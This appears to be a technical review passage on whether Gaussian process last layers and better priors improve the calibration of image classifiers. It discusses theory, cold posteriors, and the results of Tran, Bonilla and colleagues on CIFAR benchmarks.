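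The table shows the effect of varying variance in a small example with two classes and a single inducing point. The inducing point has a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 1, the prior variance is 10, and the length scale is 1.

| Distance from the inducing point | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence from the mean alone | Confidence with the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
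| 1 | 2.43 | 6.7 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 9.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The temperature rises from 1.18 at the inducing point to 2.22 far away. The variance has its largest effect at intermediate distances. Farther out, it has little confidence left to remove because the mean has already returned to zero. Much of the low confidence that people attribute to a Gaussian process's variance therefore comes from its mean.

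The kernel's amplitude, s in the notation used here, raises or lowers the variance of all images together, so it acts much like a temperature, as Liu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper. They recommend choosing it by minimising the negative log-likelihood on a small held-out set, because a large network's fit to its training data is a poor guide to its uncertainty on new images. This is sensible, but an SNGP model tuned this way has already had something close to temperature scaling, so a fair comparison requires fitting a temperature for the rival model too.

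### What the early papers claimed about uncertainty

The early papers mostly assumed that a Gaussian process would provide good uncertainty estimates. Van der Wilk and colleagues listed sensibly large error bars far from the data among the general advantages of Gaussian processes, and their experiments measured classification error and negative log-likelihood. Wilson and colleagues reported accuracy in the main text of the 2016 paper and negative log-likelihood in an appendix, and only hoped that deep kernel learning would later help to characterise uncertainty. Neither group measured calibration error.

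This literature also uses the word "calibrated" in another sense. Ober and colleagues quote an earlier deep kernel learning paper in which Wilson's group claimed that the marginal likelihood automatically calibrates a model's complexity "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". That claim is about overfitting, and a model with suitable complexity could still be overconfident.

Bradshaw and colleagues made the stronger claim that Gaussian processes with radial basis function kernels have "better calibrated uncertainties" than deep networks and that their hybrids inherit this. They argued that a linear softmax layer assigns high confidence to points far from its decision boundary, whereas the kernel does not. They illustrated this with two interlocking half-moons of points in two dimensions, where the hybrid's confidence extended less far beyond the data than that of models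 with a linear last layer. On images they measured log-likelihood, the entropy of the predictions, and behaviour on altered or unfamiliar pictures, but did not draw reliability diagrams or compute ECE. Log-likelihood depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and in one CIFAR-10 test the hybrid with a fixed β had a worse log-likelihood than the plain network because it made confident mistakes.

The kernel alone does not guarantee high uncertainty on unusual images, because the variance grows with distance between features, and the network computes those features. If it maps a strange image onto the features of an ordinary cat, the Gaussian process will treat the image as an ordinary cat. In 2020, Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in two dimensions. When they put a Gaussian process on an unconstrained 12-layer network, its uncertainty still followed the distance from the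 decision boundary more than the distance from the data, so they constrained the hidden layers with spectral normalization.

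## What theory says a better prior can guarantee

The main theoretical reason to expect good calibration from a Gaussian process is that Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average when the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood and the posterior is exact. A Gaussian process layer on a convolutional network does not fully meet any of these conditions, and correcting one without the others can make calibration worse.

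### Calibration on average

Let f be the function that governs the labels, and suppose that nature draws it from the prior. Through the likelihood, f generates the training labels D and the label Y of a new image x. The Bayesian forecast for class k is

qₖ = P(Y = k | D, x),

which is the likelihood of class k averaged over the posterior. The result is

P(Y = k | qₖ = p) = p, for every class k and every p between 0 and 1.

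This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If we repeated the whole process many times, the label would be k in a fraction qₖ of the repetitions with this particular D and x. If we pooled all repetitions with qₖ = p, the label would be k in a fraction p of each group sharing the same D and x, and so in a fraction p of the whole pool. The predicted class and its confidence also depend only on D and x, so the argument covers the top-class condition that ECE measures.

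The equality holds for each image x separately, so the forecasts stay calibrated if blurred images become more common, as long as f still generates the labels. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this. The Bayesian forecast also has the lowest expected NLL and Brier score of all forecasts computed from D and x, because both scores are proper.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, points out that inference is in general calibrated only on average over draws from the prior, not for any single parameter value. An image benchmark such as CIFAR-10 is a single case, with one relation between pictures and labels, so even a Bayesian with the right prior could be somewhat overconfident on it.

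Statisticians use the result to test their software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a procedure that repeatedly draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and computes the posterior. The posteriors should average to the prior, and any discrepancy points to an error. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also aims to correct the faulty intervals. Such simulations can expose mistakes in the computation, but they cannot show whether a prior suits real photographs, because the simulated data come from the model itself.

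### An example with coins

Imagine a box of coins in which each coin's probability of heads, θ, is drawn from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on 0.5. Most of the coins have a θ between 0.3 and 0.7. We take out one coin, flip it once and get heads. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the forecast for heads on the next flip after h heads in n flips is (a + h)/(a + b + n), so here it is 11/21, or about 0.524.

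This forecast is calibrated over the box, since the second flip matches the first for 52.4% of the coins, but it isn't calibrated for every kind of coin. The two flips match 50% of the time for fair coins and 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time for coins with θ = 0.7.

Now suppose that a faulty model counts each flip twice, or has the wrong prior, or both:

| Prior in the model | Times it counts the flip | Forecast for another head | Error |
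|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10), correct | once | 11/21 = 0.524 | none |
| Beta(10, 10), correct | twice | 12/22 = 0.545 | 0.022 too high |
| Beta(20, 20), wrong | once | 21/41 = 0.512 | 0.012 too low |
| Beta(20, 20), wrong | twice | 22/42 = 0.524 | none |

With both faults, the model is perfectly calibrated. The errors cancel for any number of flips, because (20 + 2h)/(40 + 2n) equals (10 + h)/(20 + n). Correcting only the prior would make the model overconfident, and correcting only the counting would make it underconfident.

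A better prior therefore guarantees better calibration only if the rest of the model is right. Likewise, if ECE falls after a change of prior, the new prior need not be closer to the truth, since it may just offset some other error.

### Where a Gaussian process layer departs from the conditions

Nobody knows the true prior over functions from photographs to labels. The radial basis function kernel is popular because it is simple and smooth, not because anyone has evidence that it matches the true prior. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), a theoretical study of Bayesian last layers on fixed features, notes that the optimal Bayesian classifier is unavailable in practice because the distribution that generated the data is unknown. One substitute is empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior's parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood of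 the training data, but this can overfit when the parameters include all of a network's weights.

Psychology has the same difficulty with convenient default priors, which Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) examined in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*. In their simulations, ordinary Bayesian regions for a parameter could be too narrow when the prior did not match the process that generated the parameters. They recommend adjusting the regions until they are valid whatever the true prior is. Their proposal resembles temperature scaling in that it corrects the output and leaves the prior alone, although it applies to regions for parameters rather than class probabilities.

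The learned features also push a typical GP layer towards overconfidence, because the model in effect counts each training label twice, like the faulty coin model. The network first uses the labels to learn features that pull images of the same class together, and the Gaussian process then conditions on the same labels. Training images of cats form a tight cluster in which every label is "cat", but new images that land in that cluster are cats less often. Fitting the output layer to held-out images would avoid the double counting, and temperature scaling fits its one parameter this way.

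Theory on ordinary last layers gives some idea of how much overconfidence a Bayesian last layer could correct if the features did not depend on the labels. A softmax layer on fixed features is a logistic regression. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that when the number of training examples n is much larger than the number of features d, two-class logistic regression is overconfident by an amount proportional to d/n. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) also finds that logistic regression without regularisation is overconfident on average, compared with the exact Bayesian confidence. With 512 features and 50,000 images, d/n is about 0.01. This is only a rough guide, because the constant of proportionality need not be one and real problems have more classes. But it is much smaller than the 16.5%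 ECE that Guo and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100, so most of that overconfidence probably came from how the network learned its features.

The labels in benchmark datasets also violate an assumption of the usual likelihood, which treats each label as one random draw from the class probabilities. Suppose three people independently label a blurry picture, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, and the dataset keeps the picture only if all three agree. They agree on "cat" with probability 0.512 and on "dog" with probability 0.008, so among the pictures that are kept, the label is "cat" 98.5% of the time rather than 80%. A curated label provides more evidence than one draw, so counting it once gives it too little weight. Reusing labels to learn the features has the opposite effect, and how far the two errors cancel is unknown.

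Variational and Laplace methods approximate the true posterior with a Gaussian, whose variance may be too large or too small. Even an exact posterior would not guarantee calibration if the likelihood were wrong. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) shows that posterior inference is not generally well calibrated when the true distribution lies outside the model.

An error in the likelihood may matter more than one in the prior. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that in models with a finite number of parameters the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, the Beta(10, 10) prior gives a forecast of 0.598 and the Beta(20, 20) prior gives 0.596. In a Gaussian process, the prior's influence shrinks this way only near the training data. Far from the data, the variance returns to the kernel's amplitude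 however many images the model has trained on, so the prior determines the model's confidence there.

### Far from the data: the theorem of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig

Far from the data, it is possible to prove something without knowing the true prior. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied a two-class network with rectified linear units whose last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. All earlier layers stay fixed. They take any input x, multiply it by a growing number δ, and show that in the limit

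confidence ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) × λ) ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, in other words the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain.

The proof applies the mean-field formula to the growing logits that make an ordinary network overconfident far from its data. Far enough along the line, the mean logit grows like δ and its variance like δ². The formula divides the mean logit by a square root that also grows like δ, so the ratio approaches a constant.

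The limit can still be high. If μ has length 2 and λ is 1, the bound is 0.96. Raising λ to 4 lowers it to 0.83, and λ must be 25 to reach 0.65. The theorem therefore keeps the confidence away from 1 but doesn't bring it down to 0.5 by itself. It also holds for any Gaussian with enough variance, whether or not it is a Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't show that a correct prior helps.

Most questions about ordinary test images remain open. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values have a fixed range, so an image multiplied by 100 is no longer an image. They also show that a larger prior variance lowers confidence for every input, including ordinary ones. Making the variance as large as possible would fix overconfidence far from the training data but cause underconfidence on familiar images. They therefore chose a prior variance that balances high likelihood on held-out images against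 low confidence on random noise. In the two-class case, accuracy stays the same because the predicted classes do not change.

Their two-class experiments suggest that this compromise can lower confidence too far on ordinary images. They trained networks on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. On the MNIST pair, average confidence on ordinary test images was 99.9% for the plain network and 79.4% with the Bayesian last layer. Convolutional networks tell almost any two digits apart more than 99% of the time, so the Bayesian version was probably underconfident by about 20 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 pair, average confidence was 90.5% with temperature scaling and 76.4% with the Bayesian layer. On noise images scaled by 100, confidence was 50.6% with the Bayesian layer, consistent with the theorem, and 97.6% with temperature scaling.

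They also tested the multi-class case, which the theorem does not cover, and included SVDKL, the deep kernel learning method of Wilson and colleagues. The table gives average confidence in percent for an 18-layer ResNet and its variants:

| Training set | Test images | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer | Deep kernel learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 97.5 |
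| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 53.5 | 49.2 | 42.7 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise × 2,000 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 43.1 |

The Gaussian process layer lowered confidence on extreme noise but hardly at all on ordinary test images. When trained on CIFAR-100, it was much more confident than the plain network on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-100 classes. The Bayesian last layer, trained on all ten MNIST digits, gave scaled noise a confidence of 99.9%. These figures measure confidence, not ECE or NLL, so they don't show how well calibrated the methods were.

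### Infinitely wide networks with nearly exact inference

One way to get closer to the theorem's conditions is to remove the learned features. If a network has random weights, then as its layers become infinitely wide, each output becomes a sum of infinitely many small random terms. By the central limit theorem, the network becomes a Gaussian process, with a kernel that can be calculated layer by layer. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, used this correspondence to compare two ways of learning from the same prior. They trained a finite-width convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by gradient descent. They also sampled from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process, with a softmax likelihood, using a Monte Carlo method that needs no Gaussian approximation.

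| Test images | Measure | Finite network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL per image | 2.18 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.685 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Strongest fog | ECE | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Strongest fog | NLL per image | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Strongest fog | Brier score | 1.052 | 0.846 |
| Strongest fog | Accuracy | 28.7% | 28.9% |

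The Gaussian process did better on every measure. In strong fog the two models had almost the same accuracy, so the gains in NLL and Brier score there can't come from getting more images right. Two fully connected models showed the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.209 for the network and 0.072 for the Gaussian process.

Both models had the same prior, so a better prior cannot explain the difference. Adlam and colleagues conclude that training the network to a single best set of weights is partly responsible for its poor calibration. They tuned the shared settings for the Gaussian process's likelihood on held-out images and then used the same settings for the network, which gave the Gaussian process one advantage. When they tuned all the network's settings separately, its accuracy improved but its calibration stayed about the same. However, they did not fit a temperature to the network in this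 test, which would probably have greatly reduced its ECE of 0.283. The accuracy, near 60%, is also far below what practical classifiers reach.

Their next experiment used a likelihood that is wrong for classification. They treated the class labels as numbers, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and fitted them by regression with Gaussian noise. The exact posterior then has a formula, but it gives probability to impossible outputs such as −0.3, and turning it into class probabilities requires a heuristic. They sampled outputs from the posterior and counted how often each class came out highest. The resulting probabilities do not belong to the posterior of any model, yet they were well calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under severe corruption, the convolutional version had a lower ECE and Brier score than every method in the 2019 benchmark they compared against, including deep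 ensembles. They mention that stronger baselines appeared while they were preparing the paper.

This experiment also changed the prior. The kernel of a fully connected network performed about as well as a radial basis function kernel on pixels. The convolutional kernel, a prior better suited to images, beat both in accuracy and calibration.

To reach a useful accuracy, Adlam and colleagues put an infinitely wide network on top of EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The result is a kind of GP layer, again with regression to the labels. They compared it with other ways of building the last layers on CIFAR-10 images with many kinds and strengths of corruption. The table gives the median over all corruptions, and for ECE also the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceeded:

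| Last layers | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median NLL | Median Brier score | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.160 | 0.247 | 1.517 | 0.351 | 80.2% |
| Ensemble | 0.154 | 0.243 | 1.411 | 0.331 | 81.2% |
| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.569 | 0.265 | 81.3% |
| Gaussian process | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.586 | 0.271 | 81.3% |

The Gaussian process had much better ECE and NLL than ordinary last layers, and its accuracy was about one point higher. It was roughly level at the median with the combination that includes temperature scaling, with slightly worse NLL and Brier scores, but it was clearly better calibrated on the harder corruptions. The paper describes the Gaussian process as the overall winner, which is a little generous given the medians. Ensembling alone barely helped, perhaps because the members shared pretrained features and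 differed only in their last layers.

Data efficiency was a more distinctive advantage. The Gaussian process had a median ECE of 0.062 with 1,000 training images and 0.023 with 5,000, about the same as with the full set. The features were learned mostly from ImageNet labels, so counting the same labels twice is probably less of a problem for this design than for a network trained from scratch on the target task.

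### A prior made for images

Vincent Dutordoir and colleagues changed the prior but not the method of inference. Their paper, *Bayesian Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, starts from the patch-based kernel of van der Wilk and colleagues, in which a patch has the same effect wherever it occurs. That is a poor assumption for digits, because a horizontal stroke near the top suggests a 7 and the same stroke near the bottom suggests a 2. They multiplied the patch kernel by a second kernel that depends on the distance between the patches' positions, so that the effect of a patch can change gradually across the image. A single length scale, chosen using the marginal likelihood, controls the rate of change.

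The table compares single-layer Gaussian processes with a convolutional network that uses Monte Carlo dropout. The CIFAR-10 images are greyscale here, and Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Measure | Original patch kernel | Kernel with positions | Network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Error | 1.70% | 0.83% | 0.91% |
| MNIST | NLL | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
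| Fashion-MNIST | Error | 11.06% | 10.01% | 8.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NLL | 0.252 | 0.228 | 0.245 |
| CIFAR-10, grey | Error | 41.65% | 37.82% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | NLL | 1.168 | 1.056 | 1.116 |

The improved prior lowered both the error and the NLL on all three datasets. Dutordoir and colleagues treat NLL as their measure of calibration, but the lower error alone could explain the lower NLL. The comparison with the dropout network is more informative, because on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 the Gaussian process made more errors than the network and still had a lower NLL, which points to better probabilities. It was also less extreme when wrong, with an average NLL of 1.70 on misclassified MNIST digits, compared with 2.58 for the network. On the same measure, the original patch kernel (1.97) was slightly worse than a plain radial basis function kernel on pixels (1.86) even though it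 made fewer errors, so a prior can raise accuracy and leave the remaining mistakes more confident.

On colour CIFAR-10, three stacked layers with the new kernel gave an error of 23.8% and an NLL of 0.69, against 25.3% and 0.74 with the old kernel. On MNIST, going from one to three layers cut the dropout network's error from 1.93% to 0.86%, but its NLL fell from 0.07 to 0.03 and then rose to 0.04. The Gaussian process did not show this later rise in NLL. The paper doesn't report ECE or fit a temperature to the network, though a temperature often fixes rising NLL at low error.

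### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks put the prior on the network's weights and average predictions over the posterior. If the prior and likelihood were right, the exact posterior would give the best average predictions. But when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the posterior carefully in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, its predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. The predictions improved significantly when the posterior density was raised to the power 1/T, with T well below one, which concentrates the posterior on the weights where its density is already highest. This is called the cold posterior effect, and the paper demonstrated it with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

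This T differs from the one in temperature scaling, which rescales the logits of a trained network. Cooling is also not the same as counting the data twice, because it raises the prior to a power as well. In the coin example, T = 1/2 turns the correct posterior Beta(11, 10) into Beta(21, 19). The forecast moves only from 0.524 to 0.525, although the spread of θ shrinks by much more, because a coin forecast depends only on the mean of θ. A softmax averaged over uncertain logits also depends on their spread, so cooling usually makes a network's predictions more confident.

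Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributed cold posteriors to the likelihood rather than the prior, which had seemed the obvious explanation. In most of these networks, the prior is an independent Gaussian on every weight. Aitchison modelled how people curate datasets such as CIFAR-10 and obtained a likelihood close to the sharpened ones used in earlier work. On this account, a cold posterior corrects for labels that are more reliable than the standard model assumes.

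Data augmentation is another possible cause. Training with random crops and flips shows the network many versions of each picture, while the likelihood still treats the dataset as having its original number of independent examples. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used a sampling method that needs much more computation and traced the effect in their experiments largely to augmentation. Noci, Roth and colleagues then tested several explanations separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021). Augmentation was sufficient to cause the effect but not necessary. Artificial curation could also cause it, although the effect did not appear in a real curated dataset they tried, and so could bad priors. They do not expect a single simple fix.

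*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors were also associated with better scores outside image classification, when Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games. The study did not measure calibration.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the prior matters for calibration, in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They combined four families of prior on the weights with seven methods of approximate inference. The priors ranged from the Gaussian to the Cauchy distribution, which allows occasional very large weights. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation, and varied T from 1 down to one ten-millionth. For every combination they measured accuracy, NLL, ECE and the square root of the Brier score.

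Changing the prior family made little difference to any of the four measures, while the inference method and the value of T mattered much more. The variational methods, which fit an independent Gaussian to each weight, showed a strong cold posterior effect and gave the weakest results even at their best T. The Laplace approximation had good NLL but considerably worse ECE. Methods that train several networks and push them apart were the strongest and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method and tune T before working on the prior family.

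They kept the scale of each prior fixed and tested only simple distributions on individual weights, so the result does not rule out gains from more carefully chosen priors. They also selected training settings by accuracy on held-out images, which may have disadvantaged settings with better ECE. An earlier study they discuss found better predictions and a weaker cold posterior effect with heavy-tailed priors, but it used compute-intensive sampling. With variational inference, the same study found that the choice of prior made little difference. A better prior on the weights may help only if the inference is accurate enough.

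### Priors over functions

A prior on weights is hard to judge because nobody has useful beliefs about individual weights. The documentation for *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, gives this as a reason the usual Gaussian prior leads to poor calibration. The library's FSP-Laplace method instead places a Gaussian process prior on the network's outputs, then approximates the posterior around a trained network. With a periodic kernel, for example, a user can express the belief that the output repeats. The documentation describes the resulting uncertainty as well calibrated when such knowledge is available, as it often is in scientific problems with known physical constraints.

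Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, pursue a similar goal by training the activation functions of a Bayesian network with one wide hidden layer, so that the functions it produces before seeing any data resemble those of a chosen prior. Their results show how closely the network can match that prior, but not whether the prior would improve ECE or NLL on photographs.

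*Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), which deals with estimating the parameters of scientific simulators, gives a stronger guarantee. It centres a Gaussian process prior on the known distribution of the simulator's parameters and proves that the averaged prediction is then calibrated before any training. This is easy to achieve in an image classifier. If every class has the same zero-mean Gaussian process, the average softmax before training is 0.1 for each of ten classes, which is calibrated whenever the classes are equally common but does not help tell them apart. Calibration is harder to guarantee after training, because the forecast then depends on the kernel, the likelihood and the inference together.

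## Head-to-head tests of the first combinations

Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, were the first to measure the calibration error of SVDKL, GPDNN and the convolutional Gaussian process. They found all three miscalibrated, in some cases worse than a network with ordinary last layers. They also proposed a new hybrid that did much better. Their control experiments suggest that most of the improvement came from applying dropout to the convolutional filters and little from the Gaussian process.

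### The comparison

Tran and colleagues used two kinds of convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The shallow network, a version of LeNet, has two convolutional layers and passes 4,096 features to its fully connected layers. The deep network, a ResNet, has 30 convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and 150 for CIFAR-100, and passes on only 64 features. For GPDNN and SVDKL, they kept the convolutional layers and replaced the fully connected ones with Gaussian processes. The convolutional Gaussian process contains no network, so it has only one set of results for CIFAR-10.

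They also tested two methods without a Gaussian process, a network with temperature scaling and a network with Monte Carlo dropout on all its weights, including the filters. They trained each method on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training images, with the classes balanced, and always evaluated it on the full test set. For CIFAR-10, the training sets ranged from 6,250 to 50,000 images. The dropout rate was 0.5 throughout.

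Their ECE compares the accuracy in each bin with the midpoint of the bin, whereas the usual ECE compares it with the average confidence. The reliability diagrams use 20 bins, so predictions in the top bin, from 0.95 to 1, are all treated as 0.975 confident. If a network is 99.9% confident on every image in that bin and right on 97.5% of them, the true gap is 0.024 but the measured gap is zero. The distortion can't exceed half the width of a bin, here 0.025. That is too small to matter when one method scores 0.4 and another 0.1, but it could reverse the order of two methods that score 0.01 and 0.02.

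Their Brier scores are sums over the classes, with a maximum of 2, although the formula printed in the paper divides by the number of classes. That division would keep every score on CIFAR-100 at or below 0.02, but the reported values go up to about 1.3.

### The existing hybrids were miscalibrated

In their *Supplementary Material for the Paper*, Tran, Bonilla and colleagues give the ECE behind each reliability diagram. These are the values for the full training sets:

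| Method | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.244 | 0.115 | 0.289 |
| GPDNN | 0.206 | 0.139 | 0.445 |
| SVDKL | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.182 |
| Convolutional Gaussian process | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.476 |
| Network with temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Network with dropout | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.027 |

Temperature scaling and dropout beat all three Gaussian process models in every column, usually by a wide margin. Simply putting a Gaussian process on top of the network did not reliably lower ECE. Compared with the plain network, GPDNN had a lower ECE with LeNet and a higher one with both ResNets. SVDKL was better with LeNet and on CIFAR-100, but worse with the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

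The plain networks are a weak baseline for calibration. Their ECE of 0.289 on CIFAR-100 is well above the 0.165 that Guo and colleagues measured with a 110-layer ResNet. Tran and colleagues trained without data augmentation, which probably made the networks overfit more.

Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) had reached a partly different conclusion in a preprint of the study with the same title. On CIFAR-100 they called GPDNN underconfident and the other two models overconfident, whereas the published paper reports a general tendency towards overconfidence. ECE alone can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the published Brier scores help. A model that gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.99, summed over classes. When trained on half of CIFAR-100 or less, GPDNN scored between 1.07 and 1.32, which is only possible if it put high probabilities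 on wrong classes.

The two versions also used different batch sizes. The preprint used batches of 1,000 images and the published paper used batches of 100, which gives ten times as many updates in each pass through the data. The accuracy that Tran and colleagues report for their own model on CIFAR-100 fell from about 75% to about 67%. Perhaps the preprint's GPDNN had not trained for long enough to become overconfident. If so, whether a hybrid is overconfident or underconfident depends on details of training as well as on the Gaussian process.

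### The new model: random features with dropout everywhere

Tran and colleagues call their hybrid CNN+GP(RF), where RF stands for random features. As in SNGP, which came a year later, random features turn the Gaussian process into a linear model, but the kernel is different. Write a for the feature vector of an image. The layer computes N numbers,

φ = √(2s²/N) × max(0, Ωa),

where the rows of Ω start as random draws from a Gaussian. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers. With a length scale of 1, the kernel that this approximates is the arc-cosine kernel,

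k(a, b) = (s²/π) ‖a‖ ‖b‖ (sin α + (π − α) cos α),

where α is the angle between the two feature vectors.

The correlation between two outputs therefore depends only on the angle between their feature vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0.32 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The prior variance is s²‖a‖², so it grows with the vector's length. If the features of a strange image point in the same direction as those of a training cat but are ten times as long, the two outputs are still perfectly correlated. With a radial basis function kernel, the correlation would fade with distance and the model would return to its prior. CNN+GP(RF) lacks this mechanism, so the mechanism can't explain any gain in calibration.

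The model applies dropout to the convolutional filters, Ω and the output weights. Tran and colleagues interpret this as variational inference over all three. Training minimises the cross-entropy under dropout plus a penalty on squared weights, which stands in for the Kullback–Leibler term. Predictions use standard Monte Carlo dropout.

Since training also adjusts Ω, the layer has the same form as an ordinary fully connected layer of rectified linear units with dropout, apart from a constant factor. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the model is as easy to implement as a standard network. The shared form also makes CNN+GP(RF) very similar to the dropout network it is compared with. The main difference is in the ResNets, where the Gaussian process adds a hidden layer between the 64 features and the logits.

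The CNN+GP(SORF) variant uses structured orthogonal random features to make the layer smaller. It replaces the random part of Ω with a product of three diagonal matrices and copies of a fixed matrix. The diagonal entries start at +1 or −1, and the fixed matrix needs no storage because a fast algorithm can apply it. With 4,096 features in and 4,096 random features out, the full Ω has 16.8 million entries, while the three diagonals have 12,288. The two versions performed about equally well.

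Tran and colleagues kept the kernel's amplitude and length scales fixed, because training became unstable when they learned them together with Ω. In a check with the structured version, learning them made little difference. ECE went from 0.015 to 0.010 with LeNet on CIFAR-10, from 0.051 to 0.054 with the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and from 0.050 to 0.054 on CIFAR-100.

### How well calibrated was it?

In the supplement, CNN+GP(RF) has an ECE of 0.012 with LeNet on CIFAR-10, close to the structured version's 0.015. With the ResNets, both versions had an ECE of about 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with errors of about 11% and 35% respectively. These are large improvements on the earlier hybrids. Tran and colleagues describe the model as slightly underconfident with a ResNet.

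The reliability diagrams in the same supplement give higher ECEs for CNN+GP(RF), at 0.021 with LeNet, 0.073 with the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 0.116 on CIFAR-100. Binning explains at most part of the discrepancy, because the Brier scores, which use no bins, also differ. On CIFAR-100, for example, the Brier score is 0.466 in the table and 0.452 in the diagram. The two sets probably come from different training runs. An ECE of 0.116 would mean more than slight underconfidence.

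The ECE values in the tables can't have been calculated with 20 bins and midpoints either. With that method no bin has a stated confidence above 0.975, so a model with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST would have an ECE of at least 0.02, but the table gives 0.004. Tran and colleagues must have used much finer bins or average confidences there. It is best to treat their ECE values as rough and to rely on differences of several hundredths or more.

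The diagrams also show that more data did not always improve the new model's calibration. This table gives ECE for the two ResNets:

| Share of training images | CNN+GP(RF), CIFAR-10 | Dropout network, CIFAR-10 | CNN+GP(RF), CIFAR-100 | Dropout network, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.220 |
| One quarter | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.136 |
| One half | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
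| All | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.116 | 0.027 |

On CIFAR-100, the ECE of CNN+GP(RF) falls and then rises as the training set grows. A likely reason is that the model is overconfident when trained on few images and underconfident when trained on many. More images raise its accuracy while dropout at a rate of 0.5 holds its confidence down, so the two match somewhere in between. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it fits its single parameter to held-out images, whereas Tran and colleagues used the same dropout rate for every network and every amount of data.

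### What did the work?

In an experiment in the supplement, Tran and colleagues added dropout to the convolutional filters of GPDNN and left its Gaussian processes and their inducing points unchanged. Together with the earlier results, this covers ordinary and Gaussian process last layers, each with and without dropout. The table shows ECE on the full training sets. The last row comes from the supplement's results tables and the others from its diagrams, so small differences between them mean little.

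| Last layers | Dropout on the filters | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.244 | 0.115 | 0.289 |
| GPDNN | no | 0.206 | 0.139 | 0.445 |
| Ordinary | yes | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| GPDNN | yes | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.527 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout cut ECE by more than half with either kind of last layer. Changing only the last layers made much less difference. GPDNN with LeNet had an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.050 for the ordinary network with dropout. The Gaussian process could have contributed to that gap, but up to 0.025 of it could come from the bin midpoints.

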